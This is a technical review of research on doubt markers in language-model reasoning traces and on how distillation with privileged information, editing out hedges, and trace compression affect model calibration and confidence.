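Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave a version of OLMo-3, an open model, partial solutions in two forms, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether a doubt marker appeared within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong. Then 7.4% of all steps would be errors followed by "wait" and 22.9% would be correct steps followed by it, so about 24% of its appearances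 would be justified. This is close to the precision above, yet seeing the word raises the probability of an error from 10% to 24%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, but the example shows that doubt can be informative even when its precision is low.

The signal is much weaker in natural traces. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models got about 70% right on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and about 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Traces that contained "guess", "stuck", "hard" or "possibly" ended in wrong answers more often than average. No word was a reliable sign of a right answer.

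Traces with a larger share of hedged sentences tended to be less accurate, but the relationship was weak. On Omni-MATH the correlations were −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude, and on the harder exam they were −0.10 and −0.04, the last of which could be chance. Even the strongest correlation explains only about 6% of the variation in correctness. One reason is that the list of hedge words includes "should", "would" and "rather", which often express no doubt. Hedges may also identify hard questions better than they identify bad reasoning, since the median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the exam.

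Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied this on a larger scale, with 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labeled each trace for nine behaviors, including doubt (which they call uncertainty acknowledgment) and self-correction. For each behavior $b$ they calculated

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

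Reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as comparable standard models. Yet accuracy was 13.9 points lower in text-only traces with doubt than in those without, and 16.1 points lower in traces from models that also process images. The behaviors that training makes much more common aren't the ones most closely tied to right answers, a mismatch the researchers call the Amplification-Lift Gap. The gap was already present in a version of OLMo-3 fine-tuned on reasoning traces but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Doubt appeared in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% of those from the corresponding standard version.

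A negative Lift means that doubt is associated with wrong answers, which is not in itself a reason to remove it. If doubt appears when a model is struggling, it should occur more often with wrong answers even if it sometimes leads to a correction. The negative association therefore supports the view that doubt carries some information about errors, but leaves open whether it helps.

Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts at each question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, attempts with doubt were 0.6 points more accurate than attempts without it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Attempts with self-correction were 26.7 points more accurate than those without it. Doubt may have no effect, or its benefit may be offset by its tendency to appear in weaker attempts. But the contrast with self-correction suggests that doubt helps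 mostly when the model then revises its reasoning.

Confidence calibration, in which the certainty of the wording matches the strength of the reasoning, was one of the two or three behaviors most strongly linked to correctness in text-only traces. Traces with this property were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. This gap may be inflated because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labeling, which would make it more likely to label a confident trace overconfident when its answer was wrong.

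The role of doubt also depends on where it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before and after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a reconsideration or a new alternative. After it, the model usually has its solution and is only checking or restating it. Deleting every "wait" ignores this difference. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compares traces of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter model and finds more repeated calculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones, so length doesn't fully explain unproductive doubt.

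### Skepticism about "aha moments"

DeepSeek's report on R1 highlighted "aha moments", passages in which the model stops, writes "wait" and changes course. Several researchers doubt that these passages show insight. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that prompting models to reconsider raised accuracy, but they found no such benefit when models changed course on their own. They used GPT-4o to check more than a million traces, and it detected a change of strategy in 6.3%. For their smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a change and 16.4% in traces without one.

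That gap exaggerates the harm, since a spontaneous change of course looks mainly like a symptom of difficulty. About 83% of the traces with a change came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without, and the difference shrank to about 8 points when the researchers held the problem constant. On crosswords, traces with a change were more often right, though the effect wasn't significant once the problem was held constant. The pattern also appears in models other than the small ones that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fine-tuned. On MATH-500, GPT-4o was right 33.8% of the time with a change and 65.8% without, and DeepSeek-R1 was right 20.4% of the time with a change and 54.3% without. These comparisons are not adjusted for the problem, though, and the researchers warn that R1 changed course too rarely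 for stable estimates.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, questioned where self-reflection comes from after finding phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" in base models that had received no reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of these phrases appeared in responses with wrong final answers. Some reflections confirmed a right answer or fixed a wrong one, but others introduced an error or went in circles. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also reports self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. It finds that R1-Zero's responses with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, called redundant reflection that overturns a correct result an "Oops Moment".

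Kou and colleagues present a stronger challenge to the idea that good reasoning needs written doubt. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, while 17 of the 18 still used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. The models didn't replace it with other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on". By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces started using the word. Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

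A model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", but the word can still help a model that has learned to rely on it. Kim and colleagues found that blocking doubt markers hurts such models. MATH-500 is also easier than the AIME problems in their tests, and harder problems create more opportunities for errors to go unnoticed. A model may also check its work in language that no list of markers covers.

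The use of automated judges makes the evidence on both sides less certain. In a blind comparison of 60 sentences, Kou and colleagues had experts and two language models decide which sentences revised earlier reasoning. According to the experts, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training, but according to one of the models it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. The correction counts by Kim and colleagues, the Lift figures and the detected changes of strategy all depend on such judges, although two of the three studies checked the judges' labels against human ones.

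## How a student learns certainty it has no evidence for

An editor who has the correct answer can leave doubt out of a trace, because the answer settles whatever the doubt was about. The student has to reproduce the same confident tone when it sees only the question. Researchers use the term "privileged information" for anything the teacher or editor sees and the student doesn't, such as the answer.

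The fine-tuning loss can't teach the student when the editor's certainty was justified. Following a rule such as "write assertively when the reference confirms this step" requires the reference, but the student is given only the question and the earlier text. It therefore minimizes the loss by matching how often the training traces hedge at that point. If they never hedge, the loss is lowest when the student never hedges either, whether or not it is right. A student trained on the compressed version of the counting example learns to write "the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47" without hesitation. On a new problem where it overlooks an overlap, it would probably state the wrong total just as assertively.

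An informed teacher's fluent continuation also doesn't show that the text before it is correct. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave three Qwen3 models partial solutions that contained an error. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a valid solution in 88.5% of attempts when it could see a worked solution, compared with 66.0% when it had only the question. In a separate test, the models judged whether partial solutions were correct so far. Even with the worked solution, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, although some of the misses were replies that the grading script couldn't read. A teacher model can evidently use a solution to get around a student's mistake without identifying it.

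### How much doubt disappears when a model sees the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how often a model expresses doubt as it sees more of the solution. The paper follows up the work on silent divergence, by much the same team. The researchers took 100 mathematics problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had the model solve them again under four conditions. It saw either the question alone or the question with one of three additions: a full correct solution including the reasoning trace, only the short write-up that follows the trace, or a solution the model had written earlier with the full one in view. They then counted ten doubt markers, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

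| Added to the question | Correct | Tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Short write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Regenerated solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

They rank the conditions by conditional mutual information, which measures how much the added context $c$ reduces uncertainty about an ideal correct response $y^*$ to the question $x$:

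$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c)$$

With $s$ for the full solution, $s_{\text{short}}$ for the write-up and $y_r$ for the regenerated solution, the ranking is

$$0 < I(y^*; s_{\text{short}} \mid x) \le I(y^*; y_r \mid x) \le I(y^*; s \mid x)$$

The full solution must come last because neither the write-up, which is part of it, nor the regenerated version, which the model wrote from it, can contain more information about the correct response. The paper gives no such argument for placing the write-up below the regenerated version, and it doesn't estimate any of these quantities directly, but the measured counts follow the proposed order.

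The number of markers falls by a factor of 21 from the top row to the bottom, because the text is a seventh as long and the markers are a third as dense. Part of the difference comes from failed attempts, which make up 70% of the top row and tend to contain more doubt. But most of the shortening remains when failures are excluded. For a fine-tuning experiment, Kim and colleagues collected 800 correct responses of each kind. Those written without help averaged about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for those written with the full solution.

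The write-up condition suggests that knowing the answer does not by itself remove doubt. Accuracy rose from 30% to 78%, but doubt markers fell by only 12%, even though a write-up of this kind normally states the final answer. The model apparently stopped hedging when it had a complete line of reasoning to follow, while the answer alone made little difference. If so, an editor who rewrites a complete correct trace will probably remove far more doubt than one who has only the answer.

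Prompting the informed model to express doubt doesn't fully restore its natural uncertainty. When told to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, it wrote 31.4 uncertainty markers in 3,098 tokens, or about 10 per 1,000, not far below the natural density. But the model added these hedges because it was told to, and they may have little to do with how hard each step is, so a student trained on them could learn to hedge in the wrong places.

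### How the teacher's tone reaches the student

Most experiments on this mechanism use on-policy distillation. The student generates a response, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each point in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the same model, given extra information that is not in the student's input.

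The teacher's and student's predictions differ most on words of doubt. Kim and colleagues measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.076 over frequent tokens, and for forms of the doubt markers it ranged from 1.9 times that average ("Wait") to 6.8 times ("Hmm"). Some of this gap is expected, because these words occur where many continuations are possible, which leaves more room for the predictions to differ.

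Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated the effect of giving the teacher a worked solution from the effect of distillation itself. They trained a small Qwen3 model with a larger teacher from the same family, once giving the teacher only the question and once adding the solution. Doubt markers made up 1.080% of the student's tokens before training, 1.074% after training with the question-only teacher and 0.850% after training with the teacher that had the solution. The word "wait" fell from 3.85 per 1,000 tokens to 3.79 with the question-only teacher and to 2.54 with the teacher that had the solution.

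Individual traces show which words training discourages. In one that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the informed teacher gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student had. In another that ended correctly, the teacher gave "Maybe" about a fifth of the student's probability. These are selected examples, and the average effect on trained models can be much smaller. Across five self-distilled reasoning models, hedging words fell from 3.79 to 3.62 per 1,000 tokens, a drop of less than 5%, and checking words fell by 17%.

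A model's next-token predictions can change along with its wording. Self-distillation lowered the average entropy of the distilled DeepSeek model's predictions from 0.378 to 0.248, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 0.401. Kim and colleagues also describe a reduction in a second model, but only from 0.100 to 0.099. Lower entropy means that the next word is easier to predict. A model that has stopped writing "maybe" and "alternatively" may have lower entropy for that reason alone, without being any surer of its final answer.

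Other experiments suggest that the teacher's knowledge of the answer isn't the only cause. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. The student's accuracy improved about as much as when the teacher saw a solution to the problem itself, or more. A teacher might therefore pick up the brisk style of any polished example in its prompt, though the experiment measured accuracy, not doubt. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tried six kinds of reference, from a bare answer to a full trace, and all of them lowered the teacher's probability for words of reconsideration. But when they relaxed the loss on those words, the student used them about as often as before, so the direct pressure on the words can't be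 the whole explanation.

Doubt markers don't always decline during self-distillation. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that these markers became much rarer in Qwen3-8B. But in the distilled DeepSeek model, the total count of "Wait" rose from about 34,000 to 83,000, while other markers became rarer and accuracy fell. Shen, Tong and colleagues interpret the increase as degenerate repetition. Kim and colleagues found a decline in the same model under a similar method, so the result seems to depend on details of the training.

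### The argument in *The Illusion of Certainty*

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a separate team at Salesforce AI Research, extend the mechanism from tone to stated confidence. Their models end each response with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, z)\bigr)\right]$$

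where $z$ is the privileged context and $y$ is a response the student wrote from the question $x$. The first distribution inside the divergence is the student's and the other is the teacher's. The sum includes the tokens of the confidence line, so the student learns to copy the teacher's confidence as well as its reasoning.

The theory compares $\mu(x)$, the probability that the student answers $x$ correctly on its own, with $\mu_T(x,z)$, the probability of success when the privileged context $z$ is also given. A calibrated student should state $\mu(x)$ as its confidence.

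If the context $z$ carries any information about success beyond what is in the question $x$, no function of $x$ alone can equal $\mu_T(x,z)$ (the proposition on the information gap). The estimate from $x$ with the lowest mean squared error is $\mu(x)$, and its error is $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)]$. If the success rate is 90% in half of the possible contexts and 30% in the other half, the best single estimate is 60%, which is off by 30 points either way, for a squared error of 0.09. But 60% is also the student's own success rate, so a student that learned this average would be perfectly calibrated. The information gap prevents the student from matching the teacher's confidence in each case, but it doesn't cause overconfidence by itself.

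The proposition on entropy collapse concerns the reasoning trace $A$. Privileged context makes the trace more predictable on average:

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

If the student is equally likely to use either of two methods, its choice has an entropy of 1 bit. A teacher that sees a solution using one of them may have an entropy close to 0. Zhang and colleagues argue that imitating this teacher forces the student to concentrate its probabilities, and that the student then reports this concentration as confidence. The equation doesn't establish either claim. A model can put all its probability on one method and still estimate only a 60% chance of carrying it out correctly.

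The upward bias comes from how developers choose the context. They supply correct solutions and successful attempts, which help. The proposition on optimism bias assumes that, averaged over the contexts used in training, the success rate with help is at least $\mu(x)$ on every question and higher on some. It follows almost immediately that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)] > 0$$

so the confidence target is too high on average. This is the proposition that explains overconfidence, and its assumption is realistic. In the measurements above, the DeepSeek model solved 30% of the problems alone and 98% with the full solution. A teacher that reported its own success rate accurately would state 98%. A student that copied the number while still solving 30% would be overconfident by 68 points, even though the teacher was perfectly calibrated.

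### Whether the proof covers edited traces

The full argument covers only on-policy distillation. Offline fine-tuning on edited traces uses a different loss and trains on text the student didn't write. The information gap and the optimism bias are properties of the training target, so they would also occur offline if the traces stated confidence levels that were written with knowledge of the answer. Most edited traces don't state a confidence level, so any bias has to reach the student through their tone.

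The step from entropy collapse to a sharper student depends on the on-policy loss. Suppose the student can't tell apart two equally common situations, and the teacher gives a hedge 50% probability in one and 0.1% in the other. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student gives the hedge the ordinary average, about 25%. With the teacher fixed, the on-policy loss is lowest at the normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, which gives the hedge about 3%. On-policy distillation can therefore nearly eliminate a hedge that fine-tuning on the same teacher's text would preserve. Fine-tuning removes the hedge only if it is missing from the traces in both situations, as it is when an editor cuts every hedge.

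On-policy and offline training also differ in practice. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy students did about as well whether or not the teacher's privileged trace reached a correct answer, but students fine-tuned on incorrect traces were much weaker than those fine-tuned on correct ones. Results from one kind of training therefore need to be confirmed separately in the other. The offline fine-tuning experiment by Kim and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy but didn't measure calibration.

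### Confidence before and after training

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. Their main method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is on-policy despite its name and gives the teacher a worked demonstration. Besides ECE, they report strict pairwise ranking (SPR), the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, SPR gives no credit for ties, so a model that always states 100% has an SPR of 0.

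| Before → after SDFT | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 31.0% → 49.1% | 89.7% → 97.2% | 0.587 → 0.486 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 67.6% | 97.1% → 99.6% | 0.324 → 0.321 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 33.8% → 45.2% | 83.1% → 88.2% | 0.492 → 0.429 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 67.6% | 91.1% → 98.1% | 0.367 → 0.304 | 0.351 → 0.503 |

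Confidence rose in all four cases, as the theory predicts. In the paper's own figures, accuracy rose more than confidence, so overconfidence and ECE both fell. This contradicts the paper's claim that distillation widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. The figures for SDPO, a related method that gives the teacher a successful attempt instead of a demonstration, show the same pattern. The models were severely overconfident both before and after distillation.

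Qwen3-8B's loss of discrimination on tool use is better support for the theory. Its SPR of 0.085 means that the model was rarely more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Even if all the remaining pairs of right and wrong answers were tied, the AUROC would be only 0.54. SPR also fell for Olmo on chemistry, but it rose in the other two cases.

The models' confidence carried over to tasks they hadn't trained on better than their accuracy did. After training on tool use, Olmo got 32.9% of the chemistry questions right, slightly fewer than before, while its mean confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) increased from 0.492 to 0.574. ECE also rose in the other three transfer tests, though only by 0.005 to 0.014.

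It is unclear how much of the added confidence comes from the teacher knowing the answer. In a published SDFT prompt, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could state full confidence just by copying that line. Zhang and colleagues also link the mechanism to overconfidence in commercial models, calling it a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". But developers don't publish enough about their training for anyone to test that link, and two of the models in the comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had mean confidence within three points of their accuracy.

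### Replacing the confidence target

The proposed remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. For each question, the student writes $K$ answers without help, and a checker grades each one. The new target is the share that are right:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer $a_k$ and 0 for a wrong one. With the default of eight answers, five right ones give a target of 0.625. The method writes this number into the confidence line of the student's response and of the example in the teacher's prompt, then trains with the same loss as before. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so the extra cost there is small, but SDFT needs the additional samples.

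Compared with SDFT alone, CaOPD lowered ECE in all four cases, by 0.09 to 0.25, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, mean confidence dropped from 99.6% to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%, and SPR recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. On chemistry the correction went too far, and the model's mean confidence was 38.2% against an accuracy of 50.0%. The correction also transferred unevenly. On the tool-use test, the Qwen3-8B trained on chemistry had a mean confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 64.7%.

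CaOPD also needs a way to grade answers. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how often the student's answers match one from the informed teacher. This gave an ECE only slightly higher than real grading did.

The remedy doesn't restore doubt to the trace. In one example, a model has to look up a Bible verse, and both the SDFT and CaOPD versions add unnecessary inputs to the request. Both give the same sentence of reasoning before the mistake, but the SDFT version then states a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD version 0.10. A user who saw only the reasoning would get no warning from either version.

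### A worked example of lost tone

The proof doesn't cover edited traces, so here is an example of how tone alone could mislead a reader. Suppose a teacher writes 100 traces. Of the 60 without hedges, 80% are right, and of the 40 with hedges, 30% are right.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without hedges | 48 | 12 |
| With hedges | 12 | 28 |

Overall accuracy is 60%. The AUROC measures how well tone separates right traces from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right trace is less hedged than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The probability that the right trace is unhedged and the wrong one is hedged is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability that both have the same tone is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The AUROC is therefore 0.56 + 0.38 / 2 = 0.75.

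A developer now keeps only the 60 correct traces, which alone cuts the share of hedged traces from 40% to 20%. The developer then rewrites the remaining 12 hedged traces to sound assertive and trains a student on the result. If the student uses the same tone on every question and is still right 60% of the time, every pair is tied and the AUROC falls to 0.5. A reader who takes the assertive tone to mean 95% certainty overestimates the student's accuracy by 35 percentage points.

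A reader who knew the student's record could treat every answer as 60% likely to be right. This would correct the average confidence but wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be right. The reader's Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.36 for a reader who assumed 95%. If the student had been trained on the original traces, a reader could have assigned 80% to unhedged answers and 30% to hedged ones, and scored 0.18.

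These figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. It assumes the student's accuracy stays the same. If training raised it to 75%, the overestimate would shrink to 20 points. It also assumes the reader can judge the student's confidence only from its tone, without stated confidence or token probabilities. Finally, it assumes the student stops hedging completely, although it may have learned to hedge long before it saw the edited traces. If it still hedged on half of the answers that the teacher would have hedged, with right and wrong answers equally likely to keep their hedge, the AUROC would be about 0.63.

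## Whether models become less calibrated when doubt is removed

In the most direct experiment so far, a model became more overconfident when researchers removed the doubt from its reasoning trace and gave the trace back to it. But they didn't retrain the model, and no published study seems to have fine-tuned the same model on traces with and without doubt and then measured its calibration. The evidence about models trained on such traces is therefore indirect.

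### Editing a trace and giving it back

Yoon and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, answer 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The model reasoned about each question, assessed its reasoning, and then chose one of ten confidence levels. GPT-4.1 edited the part of each trace before the self-assessment in one of two ways. One edit removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and kept the rest as close to the original as possible. The other kept only what directly supported the final answer, which removed alternatives and backtracking. The model then received its own edited trace and gave its answer and confidence again.

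| Trace the model received | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72.2% and 73.1% in all four versions with a trace, so the changes in ECE came from the model's confidence, not its answers. With alternatives and backtracking removed, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace.

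The effect of the hedges may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The printed examples of edited traces contain no self-assessment. If the model gave its confidence directly after the edited text, the second row is the fairer baseline, and compared with that row, removing hedges on TriviaQA raised ECE by 0.046 instead of 0.067.

Removing hedges raised ECE but improved discrimination. On TriviaQA, the model then gave almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%. If it had used only those two, its accuracy, ECE and AUROC would imply that it gave 95% confidence to about 60% of its answers and got about 95% of those right. It would have given 65% confidence to the rest and got only about 40% of them right. Nearly all the overconfidence would then come from the lower level, and a developer could remove most of it by reading "65%" as 40%. The Brier score improved slightly on TriviaQA,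 from 0.157 to 0.154, but worsened on NonambigQA, from 0.241 to 0.263.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the smaller number of levels, but the model must also have sorted its answers better. In the original traces, confidence above 60% closely matched accuracy, so the levels were already in the right order. Merging levels in the right order lowers AUROC because it turns more correct rankings than incorrect ones into ties.

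One possibility is that many of the hedges were habitual and had little to do with whether the answer was right. Another is that GPT-4.1's edits added some of its own knowledge. In a printed example about the Order of the Elephant, a Danish honor, the model had written that it didn't recall any orders of that name from Sweden or Norway. GPT-4.1 changed this to say that there are none. An editor with the relevant knowledge may word true claims more firmly than false ones, which would help the model tell them apart.

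The same example shows why the second edit does more damage. After GPT-4.1 removed the hedges, the trace still contained the comparison with Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway. The second edit left only a few sentences, all supporting Denmark and none hedged. If the model had seriously considered two candidates, this edit would have deleted the case for the one it rejected. GPT-4.1 kept whatever supported the final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so a wrong answer could look as well supported as a right one. This would explain why AUROC fell, and a developer can't reverse that drop by rescaling the scores.

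A retrained student could be more or less overconfident than the experiment suggests. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had learned to hedge, and reasoning models are usually right when they don't. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which covers seven models, traces without hedges were right 96.1% of the time. A model would therefore usually be justified in treating the absence of hedges as a reason for confidence, but not if the hedges had been deleted. A student trained only on traces without hedges would have no reason to make this connection, so it might be less overconfident. But it would also write its own traces, and if it no longer considered alternatives, it would have even less to base its confidence on than a model reading an edited trace.

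Yoon and colleagues also tried adding exploration to ordinary chat models, which normally do little of it, by putting three of the distilled model's traces into their prompts as examples. ECE fell for all three chat models on both question sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE falling from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA and from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA, where its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. The experiment didn't test equally long examples that went straight to the answer, so part of the gain could come from length. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, because making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces didn't reliably improve calibration.

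### A student trained on filtered traces

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents "largely untested". Zhang and colleagues measured confidence before and after on-policy distillation, but they didn't compare edited with unedited traces. To test the effect of removing doubt directly, researchers could fine-tune one base model on several versions of the same traces: complete, without hedges, without alternatives, and shortened at random by the same amount. They would repeat each run and report ECE and AUROC as well as accuracy.

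In the closest existing experiment, *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave a teacher model with 8 billion parameters 18,388 patient histories with the correct diagnoses, and had it write the reasoning that led to each one. They told the teacher to leave the diagnosis until the end, but it wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". They trained one student model with 1.5 billion parameters on the raw traces, and another on the same traces after a pattern-based filter deleted these phrases. The teacher and both students then diagnosed 2,000 new cases from the patient histories alone.

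| | Student, raw traces | Student, filtered traces | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
| Self-corrections per response | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Expressions of uncertainty per response | 4.53 | 2.12 | 4.09 |
| Confident assertions per response | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Although the filter didn't target hedges or corrections, the student trained on filtered traces expressed uncertainty 53% less often than the other student and corrected itself 82% less often. Its responses were only 8% shorter. Singh and colleagues suggest that the other student made up "ground truth" claims and then disputed them, which produced extra doubt. That may explain the difference between the students, but not why the student trained on filtered traces expressed so much less doubt than the teacher, which made no such claims. A likely reason is that the teacher saw the diagnosis while writing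 the training traces, so it had little reason to express doubt in them.

In this case, cutting text also removed a form of false confidence. The student trained on raw traces referred to a "ground truth" in 33.9% of its responses, even though it had only the patient history, and in 89.1% of those responses it named the wrong disease. It diagnosed 2.7% of these 604 cases correctly, compared with 10.6% for the student trained on filtered traces. Filtering may also have lowered accuracy in the 74 cases where the claimed diagnosis was correct. The student trained on raw traces got 77% of them right and the one trained on filtered traces got 50%, though these may have been cases that were easy for the raw-trace student.

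It is unclear from these results whether filtering made the student more overconfident. Its confident assertions rose by 65% while its accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, and four out of five of its diagnoses were still wrong. But Singh and colleagues didn't measure expected calibration error (ECE), and counting confident assertions is not a substitute. They also trained each student only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

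Filtering did not clearly make self-correction a worse guide to errors. The student trained on raw traces corrected itself 1.51 times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, compared with 1.34 times for the student trained on filtered traces, but the margins of error overlap widely. Singh and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as miscalibration, but such a ratio helps readers spot mistakes because it means the model corrects itself more often when it is wrong.

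### Compression and unanswerable questions

A model can also show false confidence by answering a question it should decline. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, 2026) tested this on models that developers had modified to reason more briefly. They used part of FaithEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a passage. In this part, the passage never contains the answer, so the right response is to point that out.

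The comparison covered several ways of shortening the reasoning. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to control the length of its reasoning, while Thinkless trains it to decide when to reason at length. TokenSkip leaves out tokens, VeriThinker adds training in verification, and O1-Pruner trains a model toward shorter solutions. The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the instructions.

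| Base model | Method | Truthful responses | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 (exact length) | 51.0% → 34.6% | 1,125 → 395 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 (maximum length) | 51.0% → 36.6% | 1,125 → 409 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | "Be concise." | 51.0% → 48.8% | 1,125 → 1,032 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% → 36.4% | 487 → 691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 (exact length) | 60.2% → 56.4% | 373 → 362 |
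| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | VeriThinker | 60.2% → 62.8% | 373 → 484 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Preference training | 60.2% → 63.4% | 373 → 231 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 (exact length) | 75.8% → 79.0% | 523 → 373 |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | 75.8% → 75.0% | 523 → 428 |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 75.8% → 75.0% | 523 → 452 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 68.4% → 75.2% | 398 → 546 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 67.4% → 73.0% | 497 → 383 |

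The large drops are all in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In models with 7 billion or more, the changes are small or positive. The same L1 method lowered the smallest model's score by 16 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by three. Small models may depend more on long reasoning to notice that an answer is missing, but we can't confirm this from the comparison because the base models also differ in their earlier training.

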